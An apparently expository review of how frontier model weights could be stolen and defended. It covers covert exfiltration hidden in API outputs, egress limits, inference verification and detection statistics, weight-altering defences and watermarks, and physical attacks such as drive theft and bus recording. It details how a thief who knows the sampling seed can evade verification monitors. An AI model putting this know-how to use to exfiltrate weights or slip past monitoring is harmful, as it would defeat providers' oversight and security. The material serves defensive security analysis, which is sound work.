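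If the daily chance of detection is constant, a median of 122 days implies a chance of about 0.57 percent per day. The 188-day theft would then succeed 34 percent of the time instead of 83 percent, the 431-day theft about 9 percent, and the 3.7-day theft through text and images 98 percent. With the overall median of 14 days, the 3.7-day theft would still succeed 83 percent of the time, but the 188-day theft would have about one chance in 10,000.

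Mandiant's figures leave out intruders whom nobody ever found, which makes detection look faster than it is. They also count from the first break-in, whereas *T* starts when the thief reaches the weights. Some intruders remain in networks much longer than the median. Kutscher mentions malware called BRICKSTORM that stayed for nearly 400 days. The estimates for text therefore depend heavily on how good the defender's monitoring is, while those for richer media depend on it much less.

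### Model sizes and traffic in 2026

Models and traffic have both grown since GPT-4. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI outputs about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size. The traffic estimate is based on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or about a trillion a day. At the post's figure of two bytes per token, that makes 2 terabytes a day, but the post gives 500 gigabytes. The post also assumes that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter, so its estimate for OpenAI should be about 4 terabytes a day.

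A reader's comment on the post gives higher figures. Google processed about a quadrillion tokens in July 2025. If a tenth of these were output and Google spread the work over ten data centres, each one sent out about 700 gigabytes of text a day. The reader extrapolated from Google's recent growth to a figure about 16 times larger eight months later. The reader also cited Elon Musk's statements that xAI's Grok-4 has 3 trillion weights and that Grok-5 would have 6 trillion. The reader settled on 1 to 10 terabytes for both the weights and each data centre's daily text, and the post's author largely agreed.

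Brown and colleagues' inputs imply total text traffic of 3 terabytes a day, of which the thief's hidden data makes up 0.02 percent. A model with 6 trillion weights, compressed to half a bit per weight, would take up 375 gigabytes. Stealing it would take 625 days if traffic stayed at 3 terabytes a day. If traffic rose to 10 terabytes a day and the thief kept the same share, the theft would take 188 days, as in the worked example, because the model and the traffic would have grown by the same factor.

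The time depends on the ratio of traffic to model size. In 2024, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* predicted that the servers running a company's best model would send out, over the model's lifetime, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than the model itself contains. If a model's servers send out text equal to the model's size every day, they send out 365 times its size in a year, which is consistent with the prediction. At that rate, a thief using only a small share of the traffic could steal the model while it is still in service.

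### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts into three regimes by how much time the defender has to respond.

A fast theft ends before anyone who detects it can intervene, so the defender has to limit in advance how much data can leave. In one example, a thief controls 10,000 servers and each leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights. For the 3.6-terabyte model, each server would have to send only 360 megabytes, or about 11 megabytes after 32-fold compression.

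An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives a security team time to notice it, freeze the accounts and isolate the servers. The 3.7-day theft through text and images is at the short end of this range. The team's success depends on how quickly it recognises the theft, so better monitoring makes the most difference here.

A slow theft, like both text-only thefts in the worked example, takes months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. A competitor gains little from a model that newer ones have overtaken, but someone who wants a model without the provider's restrictions may still find an old one useful. If the provider replaces the model partway through the theft, the thief is left with only part of the old one.

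Rinberg and colleagues illustrate their defence, inference verification, with a one-terabyte model and about a terabyte of traffic a day. A thief who could use all the traffic would need about a day, and they calculate that the defence would extend this to more than 200 days, which moves the theft into the slow regime. The one-day figure is a worst case. A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* objected that people would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The reader argued that, in practice, the thief is limited by the connection's spare capacity and by how long an obvious attack can continue. Brown and colleagues' thief is near the opposite extreme, using 0.02 percent of the traffic.

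Stealing a drive that holds a readable copy of the weights is fast, no matter how large the model is or how little traffic the service sends. The provider may discover the loss the same day, but by then the thief has the whole model.

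## How much can software and network controls limit the theft?

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. It called these limits "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is data leaving over the network). Because the weights are so large, a thief must then either send them slowly or use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can notice and block.

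### Limits on outgoing traffic

Many of the more than 100 controls in Anthropic's programme follow established practice at other companies, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights. In its full report on the programme, Anthropic called the egress limits more experimental. To set them, its engineers had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped them detect intruders. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and that egress limits were a step in that direction.

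The announcement gives no figures and presents the main benefit as a goal. Anthropic expects the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that the limits make stealing multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". It also said its protections do not cover nation-states with novel attacks, or insiders who can access the systems that process the weights. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that egress limits were still among the ten controls Anthropic listed that August. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying the six, so outsiders cannot tell how tight the limits are.

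No provider can set an egress limit below what its customers need. The thief in Brown and colleagues' worked example uses 0.02 percent of a service's text traffic, which would fit under any limit that customers could accept. Egress limits therefore work best against fast thefts, and they help more if the provider also limits traffic inside the data centre. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from the machines that send finished answers, images and audio to customers. In their example, a thief who can use only text needs 188 days to steal the weights, while one who can also use images needs 3.7 days.

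### Pairing answers with requests and checking identities

The rule that every outgoing message must answer an incoming one limits the number of answers but not their length, so the provider also needs to cap the length of each answer. Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining the rule with identity checks on heavy users, like banks' "know your customer" checks.

The thief in the 188-day example runs 200,000 accounts. If identity checks limited the thief to 2,000 accounts, each with the same traffic as before, the theft would take 51 years. The thief could instead request 100 times as much text from each account, but a provider would check such busy accounts first. Checking only the busy accounts would not stop a thief with 200,000 light ones, so the provider must also make it hard to open accounts in bulk. Both measures would do little to stop a thief who has taken over real customers'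 accounts.

Providers can also inspect the text of the answers. A simple filter looks for long strings of digits and other odd patterns. A filter Karvonen proposed in 2024 uses a second language model to measure how predictable each answer is, and flags the least predictable ones. Rinberg and colleagues consider both filters an inexpensive first line of defence that leaves a large gap, because a thief can also hide data in fluent, predictable text.

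### How inference verification works

Inference verification closes part of that gap by checking whether the model would have written this particular text with this particular seed. The procedure has six steps:

1. The API server logs the request, the answer, the seed and the versions of the model and code.
2. The verification server picks a secret random sample of the logged answers.
3. It runs each request and answer through its own copy of the model, which gives a raw score, called a logit, to every token that could have come next at each position.
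4. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token it would have picked at each position.
5. It rates how easily small numerical differences between the two machines could explain the token that the customer received.
6. The security team investigates answers, accounts or machines with too many implausible tokens.

At each position, the verifier takes the customer's text up to that point as given and predicts only the next token. If it wrote its own answer, the two texts would diverge after the first different word and there would be no point in comparing them. Because the verifier already has the full text, it can process the whole answer at once, while the inference server had to produce it token by token. According to Rinberg and colleagues, this typically increases throughput three- to tenfold, so checking an answer takes much less computing time than writing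 it.

The rating in step 5 depends on how the sampler works. In a common method, the Gumbel-Max trick, the sampler adds a random number generated from the seed to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the verifier calculates a total of 7.30 for "sofa" and 7.28 for "couch", and the customer received "couch". Slightly different rounding on the inference server could easily have reversed the order. If the customer had instead received "lamp", with a total of 2.10, rounding would be an unlikely explanation.

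Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, write the rating as

score = ln Φ(−Δ / (*σ*√2))

where Δ is the gap between the highest total and the total of the token that the customer received, *σ* is the assumed size of the numerical noise (here a noise level, not the seed), and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*. With *σ* = 1, a token with no gap scores −0.69, "couch" scores −0.70 and "lamp" scores about −9. At a threshold of −5, the verifier accepts tokens that trail by up to about 3.5.

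### How the accepted tokens cap the leak

A thief who wants to pass the check can choose only among the tokens that the verifier would accept. Choosing one of *N* options conveys at most log₂ *N* bits. If the verifier would accept only one token, the thief can convey nothing at that position. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit and eight allow three, whereas a free choice from a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens allows 16. For a whole answer, the cap is the sum

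log₂ |*A*₁| + log₂ |*A*₂| + … + log₂ |*A*_ℓ|

where |*A*ₜ| is the number of acceptable tokens at position *t* and *ℓ* is the length of the answer. If a 500-token answer has two acceptable tokens at ten positions and one everywhere else, it can carry at most 10 bits, compared with 8,000 bits in an unchecked answer. The defender doesn't need to guess the thief's code, because the cap depends only on the number of options.

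The cap is lower if the provider's machines behave more consistently. Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. About 95 percent of the points in the texts had only one continuation, about 5 percent had two and 0.2 percent had more. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, where they controlled the load, 99.8 percent had only one. Karvonen and colleagues point out that special software can remove most of the variation on fixed hardware. The verifier could then demand an exact match, leaving the thief no choices. But they expect real services to keep some variation, because providers use several types of GPU and their own custom software. In their tests, accepting the normal variation of two GPU types made small deviations harder to detect.

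Rinberg and colleagues also found a flaw in their score. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, about 0.1 percent of honest tokens received the worst possible score, tied with thousands of unlikely tokens. A threshold loose enough to accept those honest tokens would also accept almost the whole vocabulary. They therefore added a second test, which ranks the token by its logit before the sampler adds any random numbers. A token that passes the score threshold is "safe". One that fails it but ranks near the top, for example among the top eight, is "suspicious" and can convey at most three bits. One that fails both tests is "dangerous", and they count it as leaking the full 16 bits.

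### What the experiment measured

Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens with four open models of 3 to 30 billion weights. For a range of thresholds, they calculated how many legitimate tokens the verifier would wrongly flag and how much data a thief could leak. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the leak stayed below 0.5 percent of what an unchecked answer could carry, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. Longer prompts, of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, weakened the results only slightly.

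The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate for this result as 10⁻², or one in 100, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or one in 10,000. The second is almost certainly right, because the accompanying graph shows the rate as a percentage of tokens. A later test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues supports this. They drew runs of 250 answers, with repeats, from a pool of 250 honest answers by Llama-3.2-3B, and 98.4 percent of the runs contained a dangerous token. About four flagged answers in the pool would produce that figure, and the pool held about 52,000 tokens, so the rate was near one in 10,000. At one in 100, the pool would have held about 500 dangerous tokens, and practically every run would have included one.

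At a rate of one in 10,000 tokens, about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain a dangerous token, so a large provider could not treat each such answer as a break-in.

Half a percent of 16 bits is 0.08 bits per token, or about 0.1 bits per word. The effect of this limit on a theft depends on how much of the traffic the thief controls. Brown and colleagues' thief hides about 5 bits in each word, so the limit would lengthen the 188-day theft to about 23 years. At the other extreme, the thief in Rinberg and colleagues' one-terabyte example uses all the traffic and needs more than 200 days, or about six days if the thief could first compress the weights 32-fold. Verification therefore still needs to be combined with egress limits and identity checks.

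The 0.5 percent figure also depends on suspicious tokens staying rare. Rinberg and colleagues calculated it from honest text, at settings where fewer than 0.5 percent of tokens were suspicious, and did not simulate an attack. If the provider reacted only to dangerous tokens, a thief could in principle use a suspicious token at every position and leak 3 of the 16 bits, and verification would slow the theft only about fivefold. To hold the thief to 0.5 percent, the provider has to notice when suspicious tokens become too common.

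They also tested only ordinary prompts, and prompts that a thief had chosen for their many near-ties might allow a larger leak.

### How many answers to check

The provider can leave most answers unchecked, because the number of checks needed depends only on the share of bad answers, whatever the size of the service. If one answer in 100 is bad, 460 checks are enough. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who controls 0.2 percent of accounts, and about 2,300 checks would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of that thief's answers. If only one answer in a million were bad, the provider would need 4.6 million checks. That is still less than 1 percent of a day's traffic, at Rinberg and colleagues' figures of a terabyte of text a day and two kilobytes per message.

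The verifier can sample a bad answer more easily than it can recognise one, because a careful thief makes each answer look like an honest one with a few rounding differences. The verifier may have to check many such answers before it detects the pattern.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 5.1 in Rinberg and colleagues' paper applies the counting argument to whole answers. The verifier accepts an answer of *ℓ* tokens if an honest server would produce it with probability at least 2^(−*ℓτ*) for the given seed. Here *τ* is the amount of surprise, in bits per token, that the verifier tolerates, so a higher *τ* is more lenient. Because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, at most 2^(*ℓτ*) answers can pass, and the thief can convey at most *ℓτ* bits by choosing among them. In the terms of the security game, for a secret of *n* bits and a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, the verifier is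 (*α*, *ε*)-exfiltration secure with

*α* = |*V*|^*ℓ* × 2^(−*ℓτ*)

*ε* ≤ (2^(*ℓτ*) − 1) / 2ⁿ

The limit on *ε*, the thief's advantage, is informative. At *τ* = 1, a 500-token answer can carry at most 500 bits.

Theorem 5.1's limit on the false-positive rate, *α*, is uninformative at any useful threshold *τ*. For *ℓ* tokens, the limit is 2 to the power *ℓ*(log₂ |*V*| − *τ*), which falls below 1 only when *τ* is greater than log₂ |*V*|, or 16 bits for a vocabulary of 65,536. At *τ* = 1 and 500 tokens, the limit is 2^7,500, although no rate can exceed 1. At *τ* = 17 it falls to 2^(−500), but the limit on the leak is then 8,500 bits, more than the 8,000 bits that 500 tokens can hold. The limit on *α* is loose because the proof counts every possible string of tokens, including gibberish that no honest server would write. The theorem therefore limits the leak, but a provider has to measure the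 false-positive rate.

Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 give tighter limits when the receiver does not know the seed. They assume the verifier accepts only one token at most positions and a few at the rest. Rinberg and colleagues estimate from their experiments that about 2 percent of positions allow more than one token, and they treat each of these as a choice between two. Theorem 5.3 then limits the leak to slightly more than 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits in a 500-token answer.

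Theorem 5.2 has the strictest conditions and should give the lowest limit, but with the same numbers its formula gives 0.86 bits per token. The formula seems to contain an error. It is the standard formula for a channel that corrupts a known share of the symbols, and Rinberg and colleagues set that share to 98 percent, the share of positions where the sender has no choice. But a channel that flips 98 percent of bits is nearly perfect, because the receiver can flip them back. Their argument treats the forced tokens as random, and a random choice between two tokens is right half the time, so the corrupted share should be 49 percent. With that correction, the limit is about 0.0003 bits per token.

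### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues leave each provider to decide how many suspicious tokens justify an alarm. That decision is hard because, in Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' tests on four open models, 41 to 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one token that differed from the verifier's choice. A verifier that waits for a single conclusive token will miss a thief who steals slowly, but testing indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm by chance.

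The solution, called an e-process, works like a gambler's bankroll. The verifier starts with 1 and, before each answer, bets that the answer will contain a mismatch with a large gap. It sets the odds using traffic it knows to be honest, so that betting against an honest server is at best a fair game. The verifier raises the alarm when the bankroll reaches 200, because the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 200 in a fair game is at most 1 in 200, however long the gambler plays.

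After each answer, the verifier multiplies the bankroll by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* is the size of the bet. With *q* = 0.1 and *λ* = 5, a mismatch multiplies the bankroll by 5.5 and its absence halves it. The verifier keeps seven bankrolls, one for each of seven minimum gaps, and uses their average. After allowing for errors in estimating *q*, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues can guarantee that an honest server has at most a 1 percent chance of ever setting off the alarm.

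They tested the method on 1,000 simulated runs of 250 answers for each model and attack. A thief who could not see the random numbers from the seed set off the alarm in every run, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. No honest run set it off. A thief who knew the seed could hide data only at near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur, and often escaped:

| Model | Lowest leak tested (bits per token) | Runs with an alarm | Middle leak | Runs with an alarm | Highest leak | Runs with an alarm |
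|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0% | 0.018 | 46% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% | 0.026 | 100% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 | 0% | 0.024 | 0% | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 | 0% | 0.017 | 0% | 0.030 | 0% |

The 200-fold slowdown comes from the last model. Its leak of 0.03 bits per token is within the 0.08 bits that verification allows for that model, so the two results agree. The two models that gave the thief the most cover are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Rounding may change which parts a token goes through, causing larger differences, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues stress that four models are too few to show this. Each run also ended after 250 answers, and longer monitoring might detect more.

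At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need a long time to extract terabytes of weights, but could extract a 256-bit encryption key in about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Controls that rely on the size of the weights don't protect a secret that small.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested Rinberg and colleagues' classification as a simple alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It went off in at least 98 percent of honest runs and in none of the runs by the thief who could not see the random numbers, because that thief used only highly ranked tokens, which count as suspicious, not dangerous. The comparison is a little unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues never proposed raising an alarm over a single dangerous token, but it shows that a provider needs a way to add up evidence before acting on their classification.

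The 1 percent guarantee holds only if the provider estimates *q* while it knows the server is not compromised, and if the mix of prompts, the hardware and the software then stay the same. The provider must make new estimates after a software update, and unusual prompts from a thief could invalidate the old ones. The simulated thieves relied on the API returning token probabilities with each answer. Some leading providers do not offer these, which would block the tested attacks but not slower ones that need only the text.

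When the alarm goes off, Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing the accounts involved, isolating the machine and having a person review the case, since unusual but honest use can also look suspicious. A stricter provider could hold each answer until it passes the check and regenerate any that fail, which would keep suspicious answers from leaving the server but make customers wait.

### Proofs that need no second copy

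With a cryptographic proof, the verification server could confirm that a computation was correct without repeating it, so it would not need its own copy of the weights. So far, these proofs have required too much computation to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a model with 7 billion weights.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the computation. In one recorded run on Llama-2-70B, the system divided the computation into 163 chunks and proved five of them. An ordinary processor without the weights checked the proof in 46 seconds. The whole process took about 13.9 hours for one inference, which is too slow for any provider to use on live traffic. Proving the chunks took 21 minutes, and most of the time was spent running the model in whole-number arithmetic.

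### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights, one of which makes them harder to compress. Because compression exploits patterns, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 100 million more tokens while penalising similarities between the rows of each weight matrix. This made the weights 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, though the results were noisy. Even if the whole effect were an increase in file size, the 188-day theft would take only 194 to 207 days.

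In 2023, Buck Shlegeris proposed another defence, which keeps changing the form of the weights while the thief is collecting them. Many different sets of weights give the same model, much as 3 × 8 and 6 × 4 give the same product. The server could switch between them every few minutes, so that fragments stolen at different times would not fit together. But some combinations of the weights stay the same through every switch, and a thief who knows this can convert the fragments to a common form.

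Brown and colleagues showed that such a thief could restore one converted layer to working order with few resources. Restoring all the layers at once was much harder, so they did not demonstrate the theft of a whole model, but they concluded that the defence is not enough alone. Adding random noise to the weights made conversion less accurate but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 percent, and they expect a skilled thief to filter out such simple noise. Switching also does nothing against someone who copies or carries off all the weights at one moment.

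One paper favours a forensic watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a stolen copy. Its test encoded 128 bits, enough to record when and where a particular copy was in use, as tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU. Every bit was still readable after the marked model was trained on another 1.2 million tokens. A provider could give each server its own mark and learn from a leaked copy which server it came from and roughly when.

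They did not test whether a thief could remove the mark deliberately. Their extra training was also light. In their compression experiments, they changed nearly every weight and then used at least 40 times as many tokens to repair the compressed model. The mark might not survive that process.

A watermark doesn't depend on how the weights were stolen, so it could also help after a physical theft. It may even work better then, because a thief with the whole file on a drive has no need to compress it and may leave the mark intact. The owner still has to get the stolen weights to read the mark. That may be possible if the thief publishes or sells them, but if a government runs the model in secret, the owner would have nothing to examine.

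## Which physical attacks are left out?

Controls on outgoing traffic don't stop someone who can physically reach the machines. In an appendix, Rinberg and colleagues list ways that weights might leak, including the model's answers, developers' tools, backup and logging systems, side channels, and distillation. The list, which they call non-exhaustive, has no category for physical attacks. Their scope statement excludes "unrestricted physical access" but gives only two examples, the theft of servers and storage devices, so a defender has to work out what else the phrase might cover.

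### Seven physical routes

In the table below, "encrypted storage" means that the weights on the drives are encrypted and the owner keeps the key on another machine.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Does encrypted storage stop it? | Does the scope statement exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a server or drive | Entry to the server room and a way out with the equipment | Everything on the drives | Yes, unless the thief also gets the key | Yes, by name |
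| Copying to portable storage | Permission to use a machine that can read the weights | A complete, readable copy | No | Not clearly |
| Collecting drives sent for repair or disposal | A place in the repair or waste chain | Whatever nobody erased | Yes, unless the attacker also gets the key | Not clearly |
| Attaching a recorder to a link inside the server | Time alone with an open machine | Weights that cross the link while the recorder runs | No | Only if the access counts as "unrestricted" |
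| Reading accelerator memory directly | Control of the accelerator and specialist equipment | The part of the model on that accelerator | No | Only if the access counts as "unrestricted" |
| Altering hardware before delivery | Influence over a manufacturer, supplier or shipper | A lasting foothold that may expose weights or keys | No | Not clearly |
| Measuring power use or electromagnetic signals | A position near the machine, sometimes outside the room | Small secrets, such as keys | No | Yes, as a side channel |

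Encrypted storage protects weights only while they are stored on a drive. A server has to decrypt them before it can answer requests, so encryption doesn't stop the five routes that exploit a running machine. For example, an insider who copies the weights through a server that has already decrypted them gets a readable file.

Discarded drives are the easiest case to handle with encryption, but also the easiest to overlook. RAND describes discarded, unwiped storage devices as an easy and low-risk opportunity for an attacker, and cites several companies that failed to destroy the data on old hard drives. Broken drives are especially hard to deal with because the fault may prevent anyone from erasing them before they are sent for repair. If a drive was encrypted from the start, the owner does not need to erase it. Rinberg and colleagues' wording does not clearly cover this route, since someone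 who buys a discarded drive has not stolen anything or entered the data centre.

The threat model covers only some attacks that use hardware altered before delivery. RAND's best-known example of such hardware comes from Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. American and German intelligence secretly bought the company and had access to the classified messages of dozens of countries for decades. If an altered component took over an inference server and sent the weights out in the model's answers, it would act like the attacker that Rinberg and colleagues assume, and their verifier should limit the leak. A component with its own radio transmitter would break their assumption that the API server is the only connection to the outside. An altered verification server would be worse, because it could approve every answer. A provider that buys all its servers from one supplier can't assume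 that the verification server is any safer than the rest.

Electromagnetic and power measurements yield much less data. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to extract a full set of weights this way, because the weights are so large and the signals carry so little information. But RAND also cites researchers who recovered decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000. A 3.6-terabyte model contains about 110 billion times as many bits as a 256-bit key, but the key may be all that protects an encrypted copy. Rinberg and colleagues mention power analysis but not electromagnetic measurement, though their assumption that there are no side channels plainly covers both.

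### What a stolen server contains

A thief who unplugs an inference server and carries it off may get the whole model or none of it. The weights could be in the accelerators' memory, the server's ordinary memory or its drives.

Accelerator memory and ordinary memory both normally lose their contents soon after the power goes off. RAND describes a known exception, the "cold boot" attack, in which an attacker freezes memory chips so that they keep their data long enough to be read. RAND's example concerns ordinary memory and small secrets such as encryption keys. Accelerator memory is harder to reach because manufacturers build it into the same package as the processor.

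Even if the memory kept its contents, one accelerator would hold only part of a large model. Jain and colleagues ran their tests on accelerators with 46 gigabytes of memory each, and a 3.6-terabyte model would need at least 79 of them. This protection weakens as accelerators gain memory. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators has about 1.1 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough to hold the same model if the provider compressed it fourfold, to 0.9 terabytes.

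The drives matter most, because they keep their data without power. But an inference server can fetch the weights over the internal network when it starts and hold them only in memory, so a thief who took such a server would get no weights. The storage machines that supply the weights would be a much better target, and a provider has far fewer of them to guard.

If the drives hold encrypted weights, a thief needs the key to read them. RAND's second security level requires an organisation to keep all its encryption keys in a key management system. If that system runs elsewhere and refuses requests from a missing server, the thief can't decrypt the drives. Some servers instead keep the key in a security chip on the circuit board so that they can restart without help. This protects a drive that someone removes, but a thief who takes the whole server also gets the chip. The thief must then defeat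 the chip or the software to which it releases the key. RAND's experts gave standard state operations a 20 to 40 percent chance of penetrating hardware protections of this general kind, and top-priority state operations a 40 to 60 percent chance.

Encryption works better against theft than against tampering. As RAND warns, an intruder who plants something in a working server can wait for an authorised user to unlock the data, but no authorised user will unlock a stolen server. An attacker who occupies the building can use the machines without unplugging them, while they are running and the weights are readable.

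A drive from an inference server may also contain the software that runs the model, which would save the thief from having to infer the model's architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a follow-up to RAND's 2024 report, notes that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make a model. Theft of a server could therefore expose some of the owner's research as well as the model.

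### Recording the traffic inside a server

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that physical tampering can yield a complete model. The researchers recorded traffic on PCIe, the standard link between a computer's main processor and its GPU, and rebuilt whole neural networks from it.

Zhu and colleagues considered AI models sold inside products such as surveillance devices and self-driving cars, rather than models run in a data centre. The customer owns the hardware, has unlimited time with it, and may want to copy the model to avoid paying an annual licence fee. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the product had secure boot, full disk encryption and a protected environment on the main processor. These defences did not protect the model, because the data crossed the link to the GPU unencrypted.

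They first studied known models to learn how each type of layer shows up in the traffic. They then recorded the traffic from an unknown model while it classified a single image. This produced millions of packets, of which only 1 to 2 percent were useful. From the useful packets, they recovered the model's layers, settings and weights in 5 to 17 minutes.

They tested three image classifiers on three consumer graphics cards. One recognised handwritten digits, and the other two, a VGG and a ResNet, sorted small photographs into ten categories. Each copy was identical to its original in everything that affects the output, and had exactly the same accuracy on 10,000 test images (98.25, 93.59 and 91.45 percent).

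These models were tiny by today's standards. Zhu and colleagues' recorder could store 4 gigabytes of traffic in each direction. They reported that a 500-megabyte model would slightly overfill it because the link carries so much other data along with the weights, so the traffic was about eight times the size of the model. They suggested a recorder with 64 gigabytes of memory and expected it to handle all models that existed at the time. If half of that memory served each direction and the eightfold ratio held, it could capture a model of about 4 gigabytes, which is 1/900 the size of a 3.6-terabyte model.

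A recorder's limited capacity is a weak defence, because a well-funded attacker could build a bigger one. The number of links is a greater obstacle. Each accelerator receives its own part of a large model, so an attacker who wanted the whole model would have to record the traffic to every accelerator. A language model's weights also cross the link only when the service starts, so a recorder attached later captures no weights until the next restart. Providers should therefore treat an unexplained shutdown or restart as a reason to inspect the machine.

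Nobody in these studies recorded a large language model's traffic from a real link. Jain and colleagues wanted to test their defence against Hermes, but repeating the attack requires special hardware, so they logged the transfers in software and generated simulated traffic from the log. Without their defence, they could again rebuild the model perfectly, but it was a convolutional network, an older design common in image recognition. The result confirms that the traffic contains enough information to rebuild the model, but not that an intruder could collect that traffic from a rack of modern servers.

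A related risk is that an attacker could tap a network cable, and RAND lists capturing weights in transit as a possible result of eavesdropping. A provider that copies its weights to many sites sends them over many cables, so Rinberg and colleagues recommend encrypting the weights in transit. Encryption is easier here than inside the server because the network doesn't have to do arithmetic on the weights.

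### Reading the accelerator's memory

Jain and colleagues say that someone with physical access could attach instruments to the accelerator and read the weights from its memory, where they are in readable form even on chips with hardware isolation. This attacker wouldn't have to wait for a restart.

In their own experiment, they instead copied the memory with a modified version of the driver, the software that controls a GPU, following an earlier attack called TunnelS. They then had to put the pieces in order, assuming that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check against. Within about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes, or 16 layers of a Llama model.

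This shows that a raw copy of the memory is enough to recover weights, at least on a small scale, as 11 gigabytes is about 0.3 percent of a 3.6-terabyte model. It does not show that anyone can obtain such a copy with probes. An attacker who uses a driver may never enter the building, so leaving out physical access would not exclude that attacker. Anyone who relies on Rinberg and colleagues' limits has to rule out the driver route separately.

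### How likely RAND's experts thought physical attacks were to succeed

RAND's 2024 report is the most systematic attempt to estimate how feasible these attacks are. It divides attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation:

- amateurs, comparable to one person with several days and up to $1,000;
- lone professionals, with several weeks and up to $10,000;
- criminal groups, comparable to ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million, together with insiders, who have less money but more access;
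- standard state operations, comparable to 100 people with a year and up to $10 million;
- top-priority state operations, comparable to 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion.

The experts scored each attack method from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The first seven rows below are RAND's physical methods, and the others are for comparison.

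| Method | Amateurs | Lone professionals | Criminal groups and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Leaving infected portable devices for staff to find | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Access to devices elsewhere, such as in homes and hotels | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
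| Penetrating hardware protections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Break-in by an armed team | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizure of the site by soldiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Compromising services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

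Physical attacks are mostly out of reach for amateurs and lone professionals, but for states they are not much harder than hacking. Rinberg and colleagues want their scheme to help providers move from Security Level 3 to Security Level 4, the level that should stop most standard state operations. RAND's experts gave such an operation a 40 to 60 percent chance of gaining direct physical access and a 60 to 80 percent chance of success with bribery. The attackers the scheme is meant to stop are therefore also the most able to bypass it through physical access or bribery.

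The experts gave these figures for an average technology company with only basic security, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. An infected USB drive that gave an attacker a useful foothold would count, even if the attacker still had to get the weights out, perhaps over the network. A provider with good physical security should face lower odds than those in the table.

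The scores also reflect both attackers' ability and their willingness to attack. RAND says that taking over a data centre would not be too difficult for an army but would have severe consequences for the attacker and probably provoke retaliation, which helps explain the low score. The experts mostly had in mind a foreign state acting in secret. A government that uses force on its own territory has an easier task. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

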